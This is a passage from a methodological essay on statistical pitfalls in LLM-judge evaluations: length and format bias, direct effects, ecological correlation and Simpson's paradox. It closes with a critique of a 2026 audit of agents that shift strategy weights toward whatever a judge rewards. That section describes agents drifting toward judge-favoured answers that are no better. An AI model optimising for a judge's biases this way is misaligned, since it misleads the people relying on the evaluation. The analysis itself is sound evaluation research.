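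The direct effect leaves out the path through format. Pearl compares it to a discrimination case, in which a court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision if only the employee's race had been different. Dubois and colleagues ask a similar question about length. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of its comparisons with its ordinary answers. When they told it to be concise, it won 22.9%. They then used a regression to estimate the win rates for equally long answers, and got 51.6% and 41.9%. By that estimate, length accounted for nearly all of the gain from asking for detail and most of the loss from asking for concision.

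Researchers who compare strategies at equal format need to specify the level at which they hold format equal. Reasoning may help only when the model has room to write it down. If so, "solve step by step" may have no advantage when both strategies have to answer in 30 words, but a large one at 300 words. Pearl calls the effect with the mediator (here, length) fixed at a level the researcher chooses the controlled direct effect. The natural direct effect instead keeps the mediator at the level it would have had without the treatment, which here is the length of the baseline's answer to the same task. The two effects are equal in the additive formula above because quality counts the same at every length. When they differ, a study that reports only "length-controlled" results leaves unclear which effect it measured and at what length.

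Estimating a direct effect also requires stronger assumptions than estimating a total effect. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, estimated how much of its intervention's effect on quality scores came through word count. The share was 32.6% in one task (plausible range 17.7% to 52.8%) and 72.9% in another, where the remaining direct effect could have been zero. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both word count and quality, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

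Adjusting for length can fail if a model sometimes gets confused, and then both rambles and makes mistakes. A 300-word answer is normal under "solve step by step", but under "answer directly" it is unusual and often a sign of confusion. If a researcher compares only answers of about 300 words, she compares ordinary answers from one strategy with often confused answers from the other. "Solve step by step" will look better even if the two strategies are equally good on average. The causal structure is strategy → length ← confusion → mistakes, and adjusting for length opens a path between strategy and mistakes. The most reliable remedy is to randomise format as well as strategy, which Pearl notes is enough to estimate the controlled effect.

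Both effects describe what a judge prefers, not whether the content is better. A judge that cannot recognise quality will split its votes evenly when format is equal, however much the content differs. It may also reward things the researcher did not think to hold equal, such as a confident tone. Liu checked a judge's preferences against tasks with known answers and found that strong preferences did not track correctness.

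### When equal format removes real value

Format and length sometimes make a response more useful. A numbered list in a calculation lets a reader check each step and point to the one that went wrong. Errors are harder to find when the same steps are run together in a paragraph. A mathematical derivation has to be longer than the bare answer because it must show how the answer was reached.

In such cases, correcting for format can remove a real effect of quality. Suppose a judge gives no weight to length itself and a weight of 0.5 to quality. Every 100 words of derivation add 0.4 to an answer's quality, and the strategy "solve step by step" adds 400 words. Its quality advantage is 1.6, so its log-odds of winning are 0.8 and it wins 69% of its comparisons, all on merit. The researcher can count words but has no measure of quality. From a regression on length, she estimates that each 100 words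 add 0.2 to the log-odds, attributes the full 0.8 to length, and concludes that the strategy would win 50% at equal length. This is again omitted-variable bias, but the omitted variable is now quality.

Controlling for length can be a mistake even if length does not influence the judge. Suppose a strategy changes how much information an answer contains, which affects both the verdict and the answer's length. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for something a mediator causes partly controls for the mediator itself, so controlling for length here partly controls for information. This is a concern with LLM judges because Hu and colleagues found that length affects verdicts mainly through the information it adds. Some of the advantage that GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers lost in the regression therefore probably came from informative detail, not just a bias towards long answers.

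However, the same correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to one based on human votes, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for this improvement, which is only moderate evidence, but it suggests that the correction removed more bias than value on that benchmark. The correction could still be unfair to particular models or tasks, for example by penalising long proofs, even if the overall ranking improves.

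A length correction can also overrate short answers that lost because they were bad. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set won 3.7% of its comparisons. An unrestricted correction attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual win rate.

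Even when no one deliberately cuts the answers, a comparison at equal length may describe answers that hardly exist. In Jisun's experiment, removing the direction almost always shortened the answer, so few pairs had equal length. One of the adjusted estimates for the classifier was about as large as the raw drop, but its margin of error was wide because the regression had to extrapolate to equal length.

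A researcher can also subtract only the amount by which the judge favors a format more than readers do. In Soumik's comparison, readers chose markdown 57% of the time (log-odds of 0.28) and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 83% of the time (log-odds of 1.59). Subtracting the difference, about 1.3, from the log-odds of every strategy that uses markdown would keep the value these readers placed on the layout, whereas subtracting the full 1.59 would treat the layout as worthless.

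## Why a correlation can be high across averages and low across single responses

The same data can show a strong or weak correlation between length and preference, depending on whether a researcher uses the strategies' averages or the single responses. In the invented experiment with three strategies and four tasks, the correlation was 0.98 across the averages and 0.29 across the twelve responses. Liu's figures of 0.89 and 0.219 are about as far apart. Such a gap can arise without a calculation error or a biased judge. The terms of the equation that connects the two correlations account for the difference.

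### Splitting the pooled correlation

A response's distance from the overall average is its strategy's distance from that average plus its own distance from the strategy's average. In the invented experiment, answers average 166.7 words overall and 220 words under "solve step by step". The longest answer under that strategy has 340 words, which is 173.3 above the overall average. The strategy's average is 53.3 words above the overall average, and the answer is another 120 words above the strategy's average.

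Scores split in the same way. The numerator of the pooled correlation is the sum, over all responses, of length distance times score distance. Products that combine a strategy's part of one variable with a response's own part of the other cancel out, because the distances within each strategy add up to zero. That leaves a sum between strategies (120 in the invented data) and a sum within strategies (10). Dividing both by the usual divisor gives the equation:

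pooled *r* = η*x* × η*y* × between *r* + √(1 − η*x*²) × √(1 − η*y*²) × within *r*

Here *x* is length and *y* is the score. η² (eta squared) is the share of a variable's variance that lies between strategies, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. "Between *r*" is the aggregate correlation, with each strategy weighted by its number of responses. "Within *r*" is the correlation after subtracting each strategy's average length and score from those of its responses. Bakdash and Marusich use this version, which gave 0.03 for the invented data.

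Bliese, in *Multilevel Models in R*, applies the equation to the working hours and well-being of 7,382 people in 99 groups.

| | Invented experiment | Bliese's data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in *x* between groups | 31% | 14% |
| Share of variance in *y* between groups | 25% | 6% |
| Between *r* | 0.98 | −0.71 |
| Within *r* | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Between part of the pooled *r* | 0.27 | −0.06 |
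| Within part of the pooled *r* | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Pooled *r* | 0.29 | −0.16 |

In Bliese's data, groups that work longer hours have clearly lower well-being, but the pooled correlation is close to the weak within-group correlation. This is because the between-group correlation has a weight of only 0.09 (0.379 × 0.236), while the within-group correlation has a weight of 0.90. In the invented experiment, the weights are 0.28 and 0.72. If there were no correlation within strategies, the pooled correlation could be at most 0.28, even if the strategy averages were perfectly correlated.

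The two weights add up to 1 only if both variables have the same share of variance between groups. Otherwise they add up to less than 1, so the pooled correlation can be weaker than both of the correlations that go into it.

The equation is exact for Pearson correlations. It also holds if ranks replace the raw values, but the between term is then a correlation of average ranks, which can differ from the rank correlation of the averages. For Spearman figures like Liu's, the equation therefore shows only roughly how large the gap is.

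### Robinson's literacy figures

The equation became well known through Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Robinson used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth. He did this for about 97 million people aged ten and over, then for the percentages in the 48 states and in the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions.

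| Correlation with illiteracy | Single people | 48 states | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people. Most people in both groups could read, so race was a poor predictor of whether a given person could. Across the nine divisions, though, the share of Black residents predicted the illiteracy rate almost perfectly.

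The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even changes sign. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country (10% versus 3%), yet divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This is possible only if illiteracy among the native-born was lower in those divisions.

Robinson explained why a correlation of percentages cannot reveal the correlation among people. New England had 6.7 million residents aged ten and over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The correlation across census divisions uses only these totals. 4,000 residents were both Black and illiterate, but that number could have been anything from 0 to 76,000 without changing either percentage.

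Strategy averages leave the same thing open. They record how long a strategy's answers were and how often they won, but not which of them won. As pure arithmetic, moving the scores around within each row of the invented table could take the pooled correlation as low as −0.32 or as high as 0.86, and every average would stay the same. (Real comparisons would rule out some of these arrangements, because each task has a fixed number of wins to share out.)

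Robinson also showed that a positive correlation is stronger across groups than in the pooled data whenever the correlation inside the groups is no larger than the pooled one. He considered this the usual case, since people in one area tend to resemble each other. There are exceptions, such as Bakdash and Marusich's example, where the correlation was stronger inside the groups.

The studies Robinson criticised used data on areas to draw conclusions about individuals, usually because they had no individual data. This mistake is now called the ecological fallacy. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace the name to Selvin in 1958 and the warning against it at least as far back as E. L. Thorndike in 1939. In a judged experiment, the fallacy would be to conclude from the strategy averages that the judge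 picks the longer of two answers to the same instruction.

### Averages remove noise

*Back to Basics with Mixed-Effects Models* (Bliese, Maltarich and Hendricks, 2017) describes people placed at random in rooms of different temperatures and asked to guess the temperature. Each guess is an imperfect measure of the temperature that everyone in the room shares. Errors in opposite directions cancel when the guesses are averaged, so the average for a full room should be closer to the actual temperature than most single guesses.

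A single response is an imperfect measure of its strategy, because its length and score also depend on the task and on chance. Suppose strategy accounts for 6% of the variance in length and 6% of the variance in scores, the strategies' true averages correlate at 0.9, and length and score are unrelated within each strategy. The correlation across all single responses is then 0.06 × 0.9, or about 0.05.

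Averaging *n* responses keeps the variance that comes from strategy and divides the other 94% by *n*. The expected correlation across averages is therefore

aggregate *r* = 0.9 × 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.94/*n*)

With 100 responses per strategy, this is 0.9 × 0.06 / 0.0694 = 0.78.

| Responses per strategy | Share of variance in the averages that comes from strategy | Aggregate *r* | Pooled *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
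| 1 | 6% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 86% | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.89 | 0.05 |

More responses bring the aggregate correlation closer to its true value of 0.9. The pooled correlation stays at 0.05 because each point is still one noisy response, so a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. The same judge and strategies could appear to show no link if a researcher reported 0.05, or a near-perfect one if they reported 0.89. These are the expected values for a large number of strategies, and a single experiment with only six could produce very different correlations.

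The correlation across observed averages is thus usually too weak when each average rests on few responses, as *Within- and Between-Group Correlation Methods*, the documentation of a statistics package, also notes. In the data on working hours, the group averages had reliabilities of 0.92 for hours and 0.77 for well-being, where 1 would mean no noise. Bliese's correction for this noise moves the correlation across groups from −0.71 to −0.83.

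Averaging alone does not strengthen a correlation. Bliese shuffled the 7,382 people into 99 random groups of the original sizes, repeated this 1,000 times, and correlated the group averages each time. These correlations averaged −0.16, the same as the pooled correlation, and 95% of them fell between −0.34 and 0.03. The correlation of −0.71 across the actual groups therefore reflects real differences between them. The same applies to strategies. If an instruction changed neither the length of the answers nor their chances of winning, averaging by instruction would leave the correlation unchanged on average.

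Differences between tasks also add noise, which affects the pooled correlation much more than the strategy averages. In the invented experiment, tasks account for 63% of the variance in length, about twice the share of the strategies. These differences only dilute the pooled correlation, because the three scores on each task always average 0.5 and so cannot be related to the task's average length. Subtracting that average from each task's three responses raises the pooled correlation from 0.29 to 0.48. The strategy averages need no such correction, since every strategy answered the same four tasks.

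### One score for a whole strategy

Some experiments keep only one score per strategy, such as its win rate or its Bradley–Terry strength. A researcher can still compute a correlation over all single responses by giving each response the score of its strategy. All of the variance in scores then lies between strategies, so η*y* is 1 and the second half of the equation disappears:

pooled *r* = η*x* × between *r*

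In the invented experiment, replacing each response's score with its strategy's win rate raises the pooled correlation from 0.29 to 0.54 (0.55 × 0.98). The new calculation uses the same data but discards which responses won. The result would be 0.54 however the scores were rearranged within the rows, including the rearrangements that changed the original correlation to −0.32 and 0.86.

A pooled correlation of this kind contains no information on how the judge treats long and short answers to the same instruction, although it looks like evidence about single responses. It depends only on the aggregate correlation and on how much the strategies overlap in length. If every answer under one strategy is longer than every answer under the next, η*x* is close to 1 and the two correlations nearly agree. If the lengths overlap heavily, the pooled correlation is low however strong the aggregate one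 is. For example, when 6% of the variance in length lies between strategies, η*x* is 0.245, and an aggregate correlation of 0.9 gives a pooled correlation of 0.22.

The usual significance test is also misleading here because it assumes independent observations. With six strategies and ten responses each, the calculation has 60 rows but only six different scores. *Within- and Between-Group Correlation Methods* tests a between-group correlation with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus two, which is 4 for six strategies, however many responses each has. Bliese and colleagues likewise point out that ignoring the groups in a regression makes tests of group-level variables too lenient, a problem that multilevel models address.

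### A handful of points

An aggregate correlation has only one point per strategy, so with six strategies, chance can affect it a lot. Suppose a researcher ranks six strategies by length and by win rate, and the two rankings differ only in that two separate pairs of neighbors are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

Of the 720 possible rankings of six strategies, 12 give a correlation of 0.886 or higher and 12 give −0.886 or lower, so the exact two-sided p-value is 24/720, or 0.033. If the remaining two strategies had also swapped places, the correlation would be 0.829 and the p-value 0.058. A small difference between two neighboring strategies can therefore determine whether the result is significant at the usual 5% level.

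An approximate 95% interval around 0.886 runs from 0.26 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be weak or nearly perfect. Even that interval is probably too narrow for a rank correlation. With four strategies, even identical rankings have a two-sided p-value of 0.083, which fits the advice in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) to use at least five systems.

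One unusual strategy can also produce most of a correlation. In this invented example, strategy F asks for an exhaustive answer:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 400 |
| Win rate | 45% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 80% |

Among strategies A to E, the Pearson correlation between length and win rate is exactly 0. Adding F raises it to 0.96. F's answers are longer and win more often, but the correlation is in effect one comparison, between F and everything else. Anything that sets F apart would correlate about as well, and even a column with 1 for F and 0 for the others correlates with win rate at 0.97. If F's answers also cite the most sources or have the most headings, the data cannot separate those features from length.

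Spearman correlation is less sensitive to F because it uses only F's rank, which is the highest. Adding F raises it from 0 to 0.44. Plotting the six points would reveal the problem, as would recalculating the correlation with each strategy left out in turn. Bliese warns more generally that one or two aberrant groups can create differences between groups, and recommends plotting the group averages.

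Merging groups often raises the correlation between their averages. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy rose from 0.773 across 48 states to 0.946 across nine divisions. Larger areas are more mixed inside, so less of the variance lies between them, which raises the correlation across areas. Merging also raises the correlation within areas, which lowers the correlation across them, but Robinson found that this second effect is usually weaker. Sorting twenty strategies into four families might raise the correlation in a similar way without revealing anything new about the judge.

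### When the signs differ

The correlation within strategies can also have the opposite sign from the correlation across their averages. In the next table, each cell shows a response's length in words, then a judge's score out of 10. The numbers are again invented.

| Strategy | Shortest | Middle | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100; 6 | 200; 4 | 300; 2 | 200; 4 |
| B | 150; 7 | 250; 5 | 350; 3 | 250; 5 |
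| C | 200; 8 | 300; 6 | 400; 4 | 300; 6 |

Strategies with longer answers score higher, and the aggregate correlation is 1. Within each strategy, longer answers score lower, and the within-strategy correlation is −1. Since 20% of the variance in each variable lies between strategies, the pooled correlation is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

Data like these are quite plausible. Strategy C might tell the model to check its work, which makes the answers better and somewhat longer. Among answers to the same instruction, extra length might be mostly padding, and padding counted against answers in Lukassen and colleagues' tests of 2026 judges.

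The pooled correlation also depends on how much the lengths vary within each strategy. If the shortest and longest answers were 10 words from their strategy's average instead of 100, and the scores stayed the same, the pooled correlation would be +0.26, even though longer answers would still score lower within every strategy. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation in the pooled data has the opposite sign in every subgroup.

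*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the paradox with a simplified version of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women were admitted. But in one faculty the rates were 91% for men and 97% for women, and in the other they were 20% and 33%. Women did better in both, but 30% of them applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants, compared with 10% of the men. The ranking of two strategies could reverse in the same way if they were tested on different sets of tasks.

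Reversals also occur in measured data. Kievit and colleagues mention that people who respond faster in mental tests tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Mind the level*, a critique of two studies that compared nations, cites a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across countries, whereas meta-analyses of individuals find a positive correlation.

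The frequency of full reversals is hard to estimate. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables had one, but the rate in real data may differ. They suspect that many cases go unnoticed, partly because people are bad at spotting them. In one set of experiments, participants correctly identified every relevant fact about a case like Berkeley and still concluded that the university discriminated against women.

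### Choosing a level

The paradox is named after Simpson, who described it in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951). In Simpson's example, the link exists in both subgroups and vanishes, rather than reverses, when they are combined. Simpson used the same numbers for two scenarios. In one, a baby has dirtied some cards in a pack while playing with them, and an investigator asks whether a card's color is related to its being a court card (a king, queen or knave). In the other, male and female patients are either treated or untreated.

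| | Red, among court cards; or alive, among untreated patients | Red, among plain cards; or alive, among treated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty cards; or males | 4 of 7 (57%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Clean cards; or females | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| All | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

For the cards, Simpson considers the bottom row the sensible answer, because a normal pack has no link between color and court cards. For the patients, the treatment looks useless in the bottom row, but it helps both males and females, so Simpson thinks the treatment can hardly be rejected. The numbers are identical, so no calculation could tell the two cases apart. The subgroups came about in different ways. The baby preferred red cards and court cards, so the dirt was a result of the two things under study, whereas the patients' sex was settled before any treatment.

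In a judged experiment, the strategy is chosen before any answer is generated, and it can affect the verdict in ways other than through length. To isolate the effect of length, it makes sense to compare answers produced by the same strategy. The averages are the right data for testing whether the strategies that produce longer answers are also the ones that win, and a weak correlation among single responses does not undermine that result.

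Correlations across single responses are not necessarily more trustworthy than correlations across averages, even though the judge reads single responses. Within a strategy, for example, a confused model may both ramble and make mistakes, so length can correlate with errors without causing them. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises a similar assumption by many researchers in epidemiology, that links between individuals reflect causes better than links between groups do.

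The pooled correlation is the hardest of the three to interpret. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of an infant mortality study that used county averages, demonstrates the ecological fallacy with 16 invented individuals in four groups. Two variables correlate at 0.998 across the group averages and at −0.072 across all 16 individuals pooled together. Subtracting the group averages from the published numbers gives a correlation of −0.94 within the groups. The pooled figure is close to zero because the strong positive correlation between groups and the strong negative one within them nearly cancel.

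A pooled correlation measures how well length predicts a response's score when the strategy that produced it is unknown. It applies only to the mix of strategies in the pool, and adding a strategy with very long answers could change it. Pooling can also make comparisons more stable. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that pooled Pearson correlations ranked automatic quality metrics more consistently than the other correlation measures did. But a consistent ranking can still mix differences between systems with differences within them.

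Kievit and colleagues advise researchers to propose a mechanism, state the level at which it operates, and check that the data come from that level. "This judge rewards length" is a claim about what happens when one answer gets longer, so six strategy averages cannot establish it. Kievit and colleagues consider an intervention on single individuals the strongest test. For a judge, the equivalent is to lengthen an answer without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes.

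## A 2026 study in which the two correlations disagreed

Liu's June 2026 audit was mainly intended to measure how agents drift as they adapt to a judge. Such an agent tries several strategies, collects the judge's verdicts and uses the winning strategies more often. If the judge favours one kind of answer, the agent drifts towards it even when the answers get no better. The comparison with length tests a rival explanation for this drift.

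### How the agent adapts

A companion paper, *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), describes the procedure and supplies the weights used in the format check. The agent has eleven strategies, each with a weight that sets the probability of drawing it. All weights start at 1/11, or 9.1%. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent draws a strategy at random according to the weights.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-chat, answers a task twice, once under the drawn strategy and once under a fixed baseline called step_by_step.
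3. The judge, GPT-4o, picks the better answer.
4. The agent multiplies the drawn strategy's weight by 1.08 after a win or 0.96 after a loss, then rescales all eleven weights so that they add up to 1.

A first win raises a weight from 9.1% to 9.7%, and a first loss lowers it to 8.8%. The table shows the weights after one run of 16 rounds. The descriptions of the instructions follow *EPC* (2026), an anonymous protocol paper from July that standardizes the method.

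| Strategy | What the instruction asks for | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| step_by_step | Show each step of the reasoning | 48.4% |
| evidence_cite | Cite specific facts | 19.2% |
| first_principles | Derive the answer from first principles | 6.0% |
| synthesis | Combine several perspectives | 6.0% |
| aesthetic_frame | Use an aesthetic framework | 6.0% |
| counterfactual | Consider other scenarios and edge cases | 3.4% |
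| critical_check | Answer, then review and revise | 3.3% |
| analogy_meta | Use analogies and examples | 2.7% |
| spatial_decompose | Break the problem into geometric parts | 2.1% |
| creative_leap | Look for unconventional solutions | 2.0% |
| visual_grounding | Form a mental image first | 1.0% |

Liu summarizes such a list with the preference collapse index (PCI), the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The PCI is 0 when all weights are equal and, with eleven strategies, would be 3.16 if one of them had all the weight.

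| Judge | PCI |
|---|---|
| Correctness check where the task has a right answer, coin flip elsewhere | 0.251 |
| DeepSeek-chat, judging its own answers | 0.461 |
| Coin flip, average of 200 simulated runs | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o | 1.464 |

Liu attributes the gap between 0.251 and 1.464 to the judge's bias, but ties in the correctness check are a simpler explanation for part of it. The check records a tie when both answers are right or both are wrong, and a tie doesn't change the weights, so they have fewer chances to diverge.

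The audit extends this work to 122 runs under eight conditions. It mostly measures coupling, the extent to which preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The agent trains first on ordinary text tasks, such as explaining how a vaccine works, and then on visually themed tasks, such as describing how to photograph a sunset. Liu compares its final weights with those of an agent trained only on the visual tasks. The coupling coefficient is the distance between the two sets of weights divided by the size of the second set, so 0 means the text training had no effect on the final weights.

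Average coupling ranged from 0.00 to 1.18. With GPT-4o as the judge, it was strong in eight runs in May and close to zero in eight more in June. Liu attributes the change to a silent update of the model. *EPC* warns that these runs reached GPT-4o through third-party services, which may have affected the results. In either case, the weights in the table come from one run, made while the judge's behavior was unstable.

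### The format check

For the format check, Liu fixed a threshold of 0.7 in advance. The correlation between average length and weight was 0.89, well above the threshold, but the correlation across the 60 individual answers (six strategies on ten tasks) was only 0.219. The step_by_step strategy had the largest weight and the longest answers on average, at 1,428 characters, though individual answers ranged from 45 to 2,509.

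Liu concludes that format is not the only thing driving the agent's preferences, and describes PCI as a measure of convergence that reflects both format and reasoning. The audit includes three arguments for this conclusion in addition to the low correlation across single answers.

The ranking of strategies changed when Liu made wins and losses count equally, at 0.06 each. A judge that rewarded only length should have produced the same ranking under both rules. But *EPC* notes that this test fell in the period when GPT-4o's behavior shifted, so the judge may have changed along with the rule. If the rule alone changed the ranking, that would be a reason to distrust the weights as a measure of preference, but it would be little evidence about whether the judge rewarded length.

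Liu also points to a run in which the favorite was synthesis on text tasks and step_by_step on visual tasks, but the two swapped when the agent had first trained on the other kind of task. A fixed preference for long answers could not easily explain this. However, the companion paper reports that the direction of the swap did not replicate consistently. A preference for format can also vary by task, as in Soumik's tests, where Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown in maths but had no preference in creative writing.

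The remaining argument is that coupling persisted when Liu removed step_by_step from the strategies the agent could draw. In ten runs with another judge, qwen3.7-max, the coefficients were 1.04 and 1.08 in the two directions. This is good evidence that coupling does not require the baseline to be among the candidates. It does not rule out an effect of length, which could also influence verdicts on the other ten strategies. Coupling also appeared in reruns with capped answers, but a coupling coefficient does not measure which answers the judge preferred.

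That leaves the drop from 0.89 to 0.219 as the main evidence.

### What the 60 points contain

The drop would be informative if each of the 60 answers had its own verdict, but they probably did not. The run that produced the weights had 16 rounds and so only 16 verdicts, spread over eleven strategies, which cannot cover every combination of six strategies and ten tasks. Unless Liu had the judge assess the 60 answers separately, the only preference score available for all of them is their strategy's weight.

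The calculations from here on are not Liu's, and those in the next few paragraphs assume that each answer received its strategy's weight. Under that assumption, the pooled correlation equals the aggregate correlation times η for length, so η is 0.219 divided by 0.89, or 0.246. The square of η is the share of variance in length that lies between strategies, which is roughly 6%. The other 94% lies within them.

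On this reading, the low correlation only shows that the strategies overlap heavily in length. It would then not be evidence about the judge, even though it is the main evidence that something besides format drives the preferences.

The 6% also casts doubt on the higher correlation. If the instructions had no effect on length, sorting the 60 answers at random into six groups of ten would put, on average, 5/59 or 8.5% of the variance in length between groups. But all six strategies answered the same ten tasks. If the task largely determines the length, this benchmark should be lower, and a comparison within tasks might find a real difference between strategies. Still, the strategies' average lengths may be close enough for chance to have decided much of their order, and the 0.89 depends entirely on that order.

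The ten step_by_step answers range from 45 to 2,509 characters, which suggests a standard deviation of around 800. With a different ten tasks, the average of 1,428 could easily have been 250 characters higher or lower.

For a correlation of 0.219 among 60 independent observations, the standard test gives a p-value of 0.093 and a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.45. If the observations are independent, the result is compatible with either no link or a moderate one, so a failure to reach significance would not have ruled out bias in the judge. But if the 60 answers have only six different weights, the interval doesn't describe the real uncertainty.

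Liu also measured the overlap between answers, which averaged 0.066 under the same strategy and 0.061 under different strategies. The small difference is only weak evidence that the instructions hardly change what the model writes. With one answer per task, two answers under the same strategy always address different tasks, so they would have little in common under any instruction. A better test would compare answers to the same task under different strategies, ideally alongside repeated answers under one strategy to show how much the model varies by itself.

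### How step_by_step competes with itself

The strategy with the largest weight, step_by_step, is also the baseline. When the agent draws it, the judge compares two answers to the same task under the same instruction, so a win cannot show that the judge prefers step_by_step to any other strategy. Its weight can also rise when another strategy loses, because the loss lowers that strategy's weight and the rescaling raises the rest. Those gains do reflect a comparison between strategies, but every other strategy that the agent did not draw in that round gains too.

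The self-comparisons favor step_by_step because a win moves the weight twice as far as a loss. Liu (2026) points out in *Calibrating the Evaluator* that a strategy gains weight if it wins more than 33% of its comparisons. A judge with no preference between two step_by_step answers would pick the drawn one about half the time, so the weight would tend to grow. The agent would then draw the strategy more often, giving the weight more chances to grow.

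The order of the answers might add to this. The prompt in *EPC* always shows the drawn strategy's answer first, so a judge that favors the first answer in close calls would let step_by_step beat itself nearly every time. According to the companion paper, however, the order alternated between rounds, which would remove the advantage from position but not the one from unequal updates.

Liu acknowledges the problem and uses the coin-flip judge to measure its size. GPT-4o's PCI is about twice the coin-flip average, so purely random verdicts are unlikely to explain it. It remains unclear how much of the 48.4% comes from the judge and how much from the head start. PCI cannot separate the two, because it would be the same if any other strategy had ranked first with the same weights.

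Short runs are also noisy. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) used a related procedure with five strategies and 20 rounds per pair of agents, and measured how far the verdicts shifted an agent's weights. A coin flip shifted them by 0.169 on average and real judges by 0.149, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.589). In another comparison in the same paper, the shift was 0.134 for the coin flip and 0.202 for real judges. Real judges were expected to produce the larger shift, but with six pairs on each side the difference could also be chance (p = 0.18).

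If no two of the six strategies tie, leaving step_by_step out of the format check lowers the aggregate correlation between length and weight from 0.89 to 0.80, with an exact p-value of 0.13. Without ties, the 0.89 must be a rounded 0.886, which results when two separate pairs of neighbors swap places between the rankings. Both swaps are among the other five strategies, because step_by_step ranks first on both length and weight. Longer answers would still go with larger weights, but with only five strategies, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

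### Weights that do not fit the stated rule

The published weights cannot have come from the rule in the companion paper. Suppose the agent drew step_by_step in all 16 rounds and it won every time. Its weight would grow by a factor of 1.08^16, or 3.43, before rescaling, while the other ten weights stayed the same. Its share would be 3.43 / (3.43 + 10), or 25.5%. Reaching 48.4% would take about 29 wins in a row. The PCI after 16 straight wins would be 0.57, so this rule could not produce even the coin-flip average of 0.716.

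Liu describes a variant in *Contagion Networks* that also lowers the loser's weight. It would bring the share to only 27%.

The version in *EPC* does fit. The agent adds 0.08 to a strategy's weight after a win or subtracts 0.04 after a loss, then rescales the weights. Eight straight wins would raise a strategy's weight from 9.1% to 51%.

The companion paper gives a PCI of 1.348 for text tasks and 1.464 for visual tasks, and the two kinds of task alternated during the run. Undoing one additive win by step_by_step lowers the PCI of the published weights from 1.46 to 1.35, so the two figures look like the same run measured one round apart. A single verdict would be enough to produce the difference, which Liu interprets as a sign that preferences collapse further on visual tasks.

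If the run did use addition, the smaller weights are hard to interpret. Two strategies that each lost once would end up equal under multiplication, but under addition they end up unequal if they lost in different rounds, because every later rescaling changes the size of the earlier loss. The gap between 3.4% for counterfactual and 3.3% for critical_check may only reflect which one the agent drew first. A Spearman correlation still treats that gap as a full rank, the same as the gap between 48.4% and 19.2%.

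Three strategies also ended on the same weight of 6.0%. The agent probably never drew them, since 16 draws average fewer than two per strategy. If so, first_principles and synthesis rank above counterfactual without having won a comparison, and any undrawn strategy among the six in the format check would contribute a rank that does not reflect the judge's preferences.

### What the judge could see

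The prompt in *EPC* gives the judge the name of each strategy and only the first 300 characters of each answer. The protocol dates from July, and the May run may have used a different prompt. If it used this one, GPT-4o received about a fifth of an average step_by_step answer, and all answers longer than 300 characters looked equally long.

In that case, total length could hardly have influenced the verdicts, except when an answer was very short. The correlation of 0.89 would need another explanation, such as chance or differences in how the strategies open an answer. The strategy names might even have influenced the judge, since "step_by_step" and "evidence_cite" sound more reliable than "creative_leap". Layout could still have mattered, because a heading or the start of a numbered list fits into 300 characters.

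Oddly, *EPC* also lists the format problem among its known pitfalls and states that PCI partly reflects a preference for longer output. It bases this claim on both correlations. With *EPC*'s own prompt, a preference for length could have affected only answers shorter than the cut-off.

### The data that would decide the matter

Whether GPT-4o rewarded length in this experiment cannot be determined from the weights, because they do not preserve the individual verdicts. A useful record would have one row per comparison, with the task, both strategies, the length of each answer in full and as shown to the judge, the order of the answers, and the verdict. The output that *EPC* asks researchers to publish includes coupling coefficients and, preferably, the weights from each run, but not individual verdicts or answer lengths.

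The rounds that paired two step_by_step answers would be the most valuable. They can't be used to compare strategies, but they are close to a natural experiment on length because both answers share a task and an instruction. If the longer answer won about half of these rounds, a strong preference for length would be unlikely. If it won 70%, the judge would be rewarding length or something that correlates with it, such as extra information.

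A 16-round run has too few of these comparisons, but the audit's 122 runs should contain many more. About 200 comparisons, all with the same version of the judge, would give a margin of error of 7 points. The question in the remaining rounds is whether step_by_step still beats other strategies when its answer is the shorter one.

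## The same gap in judge agreement and metric validation

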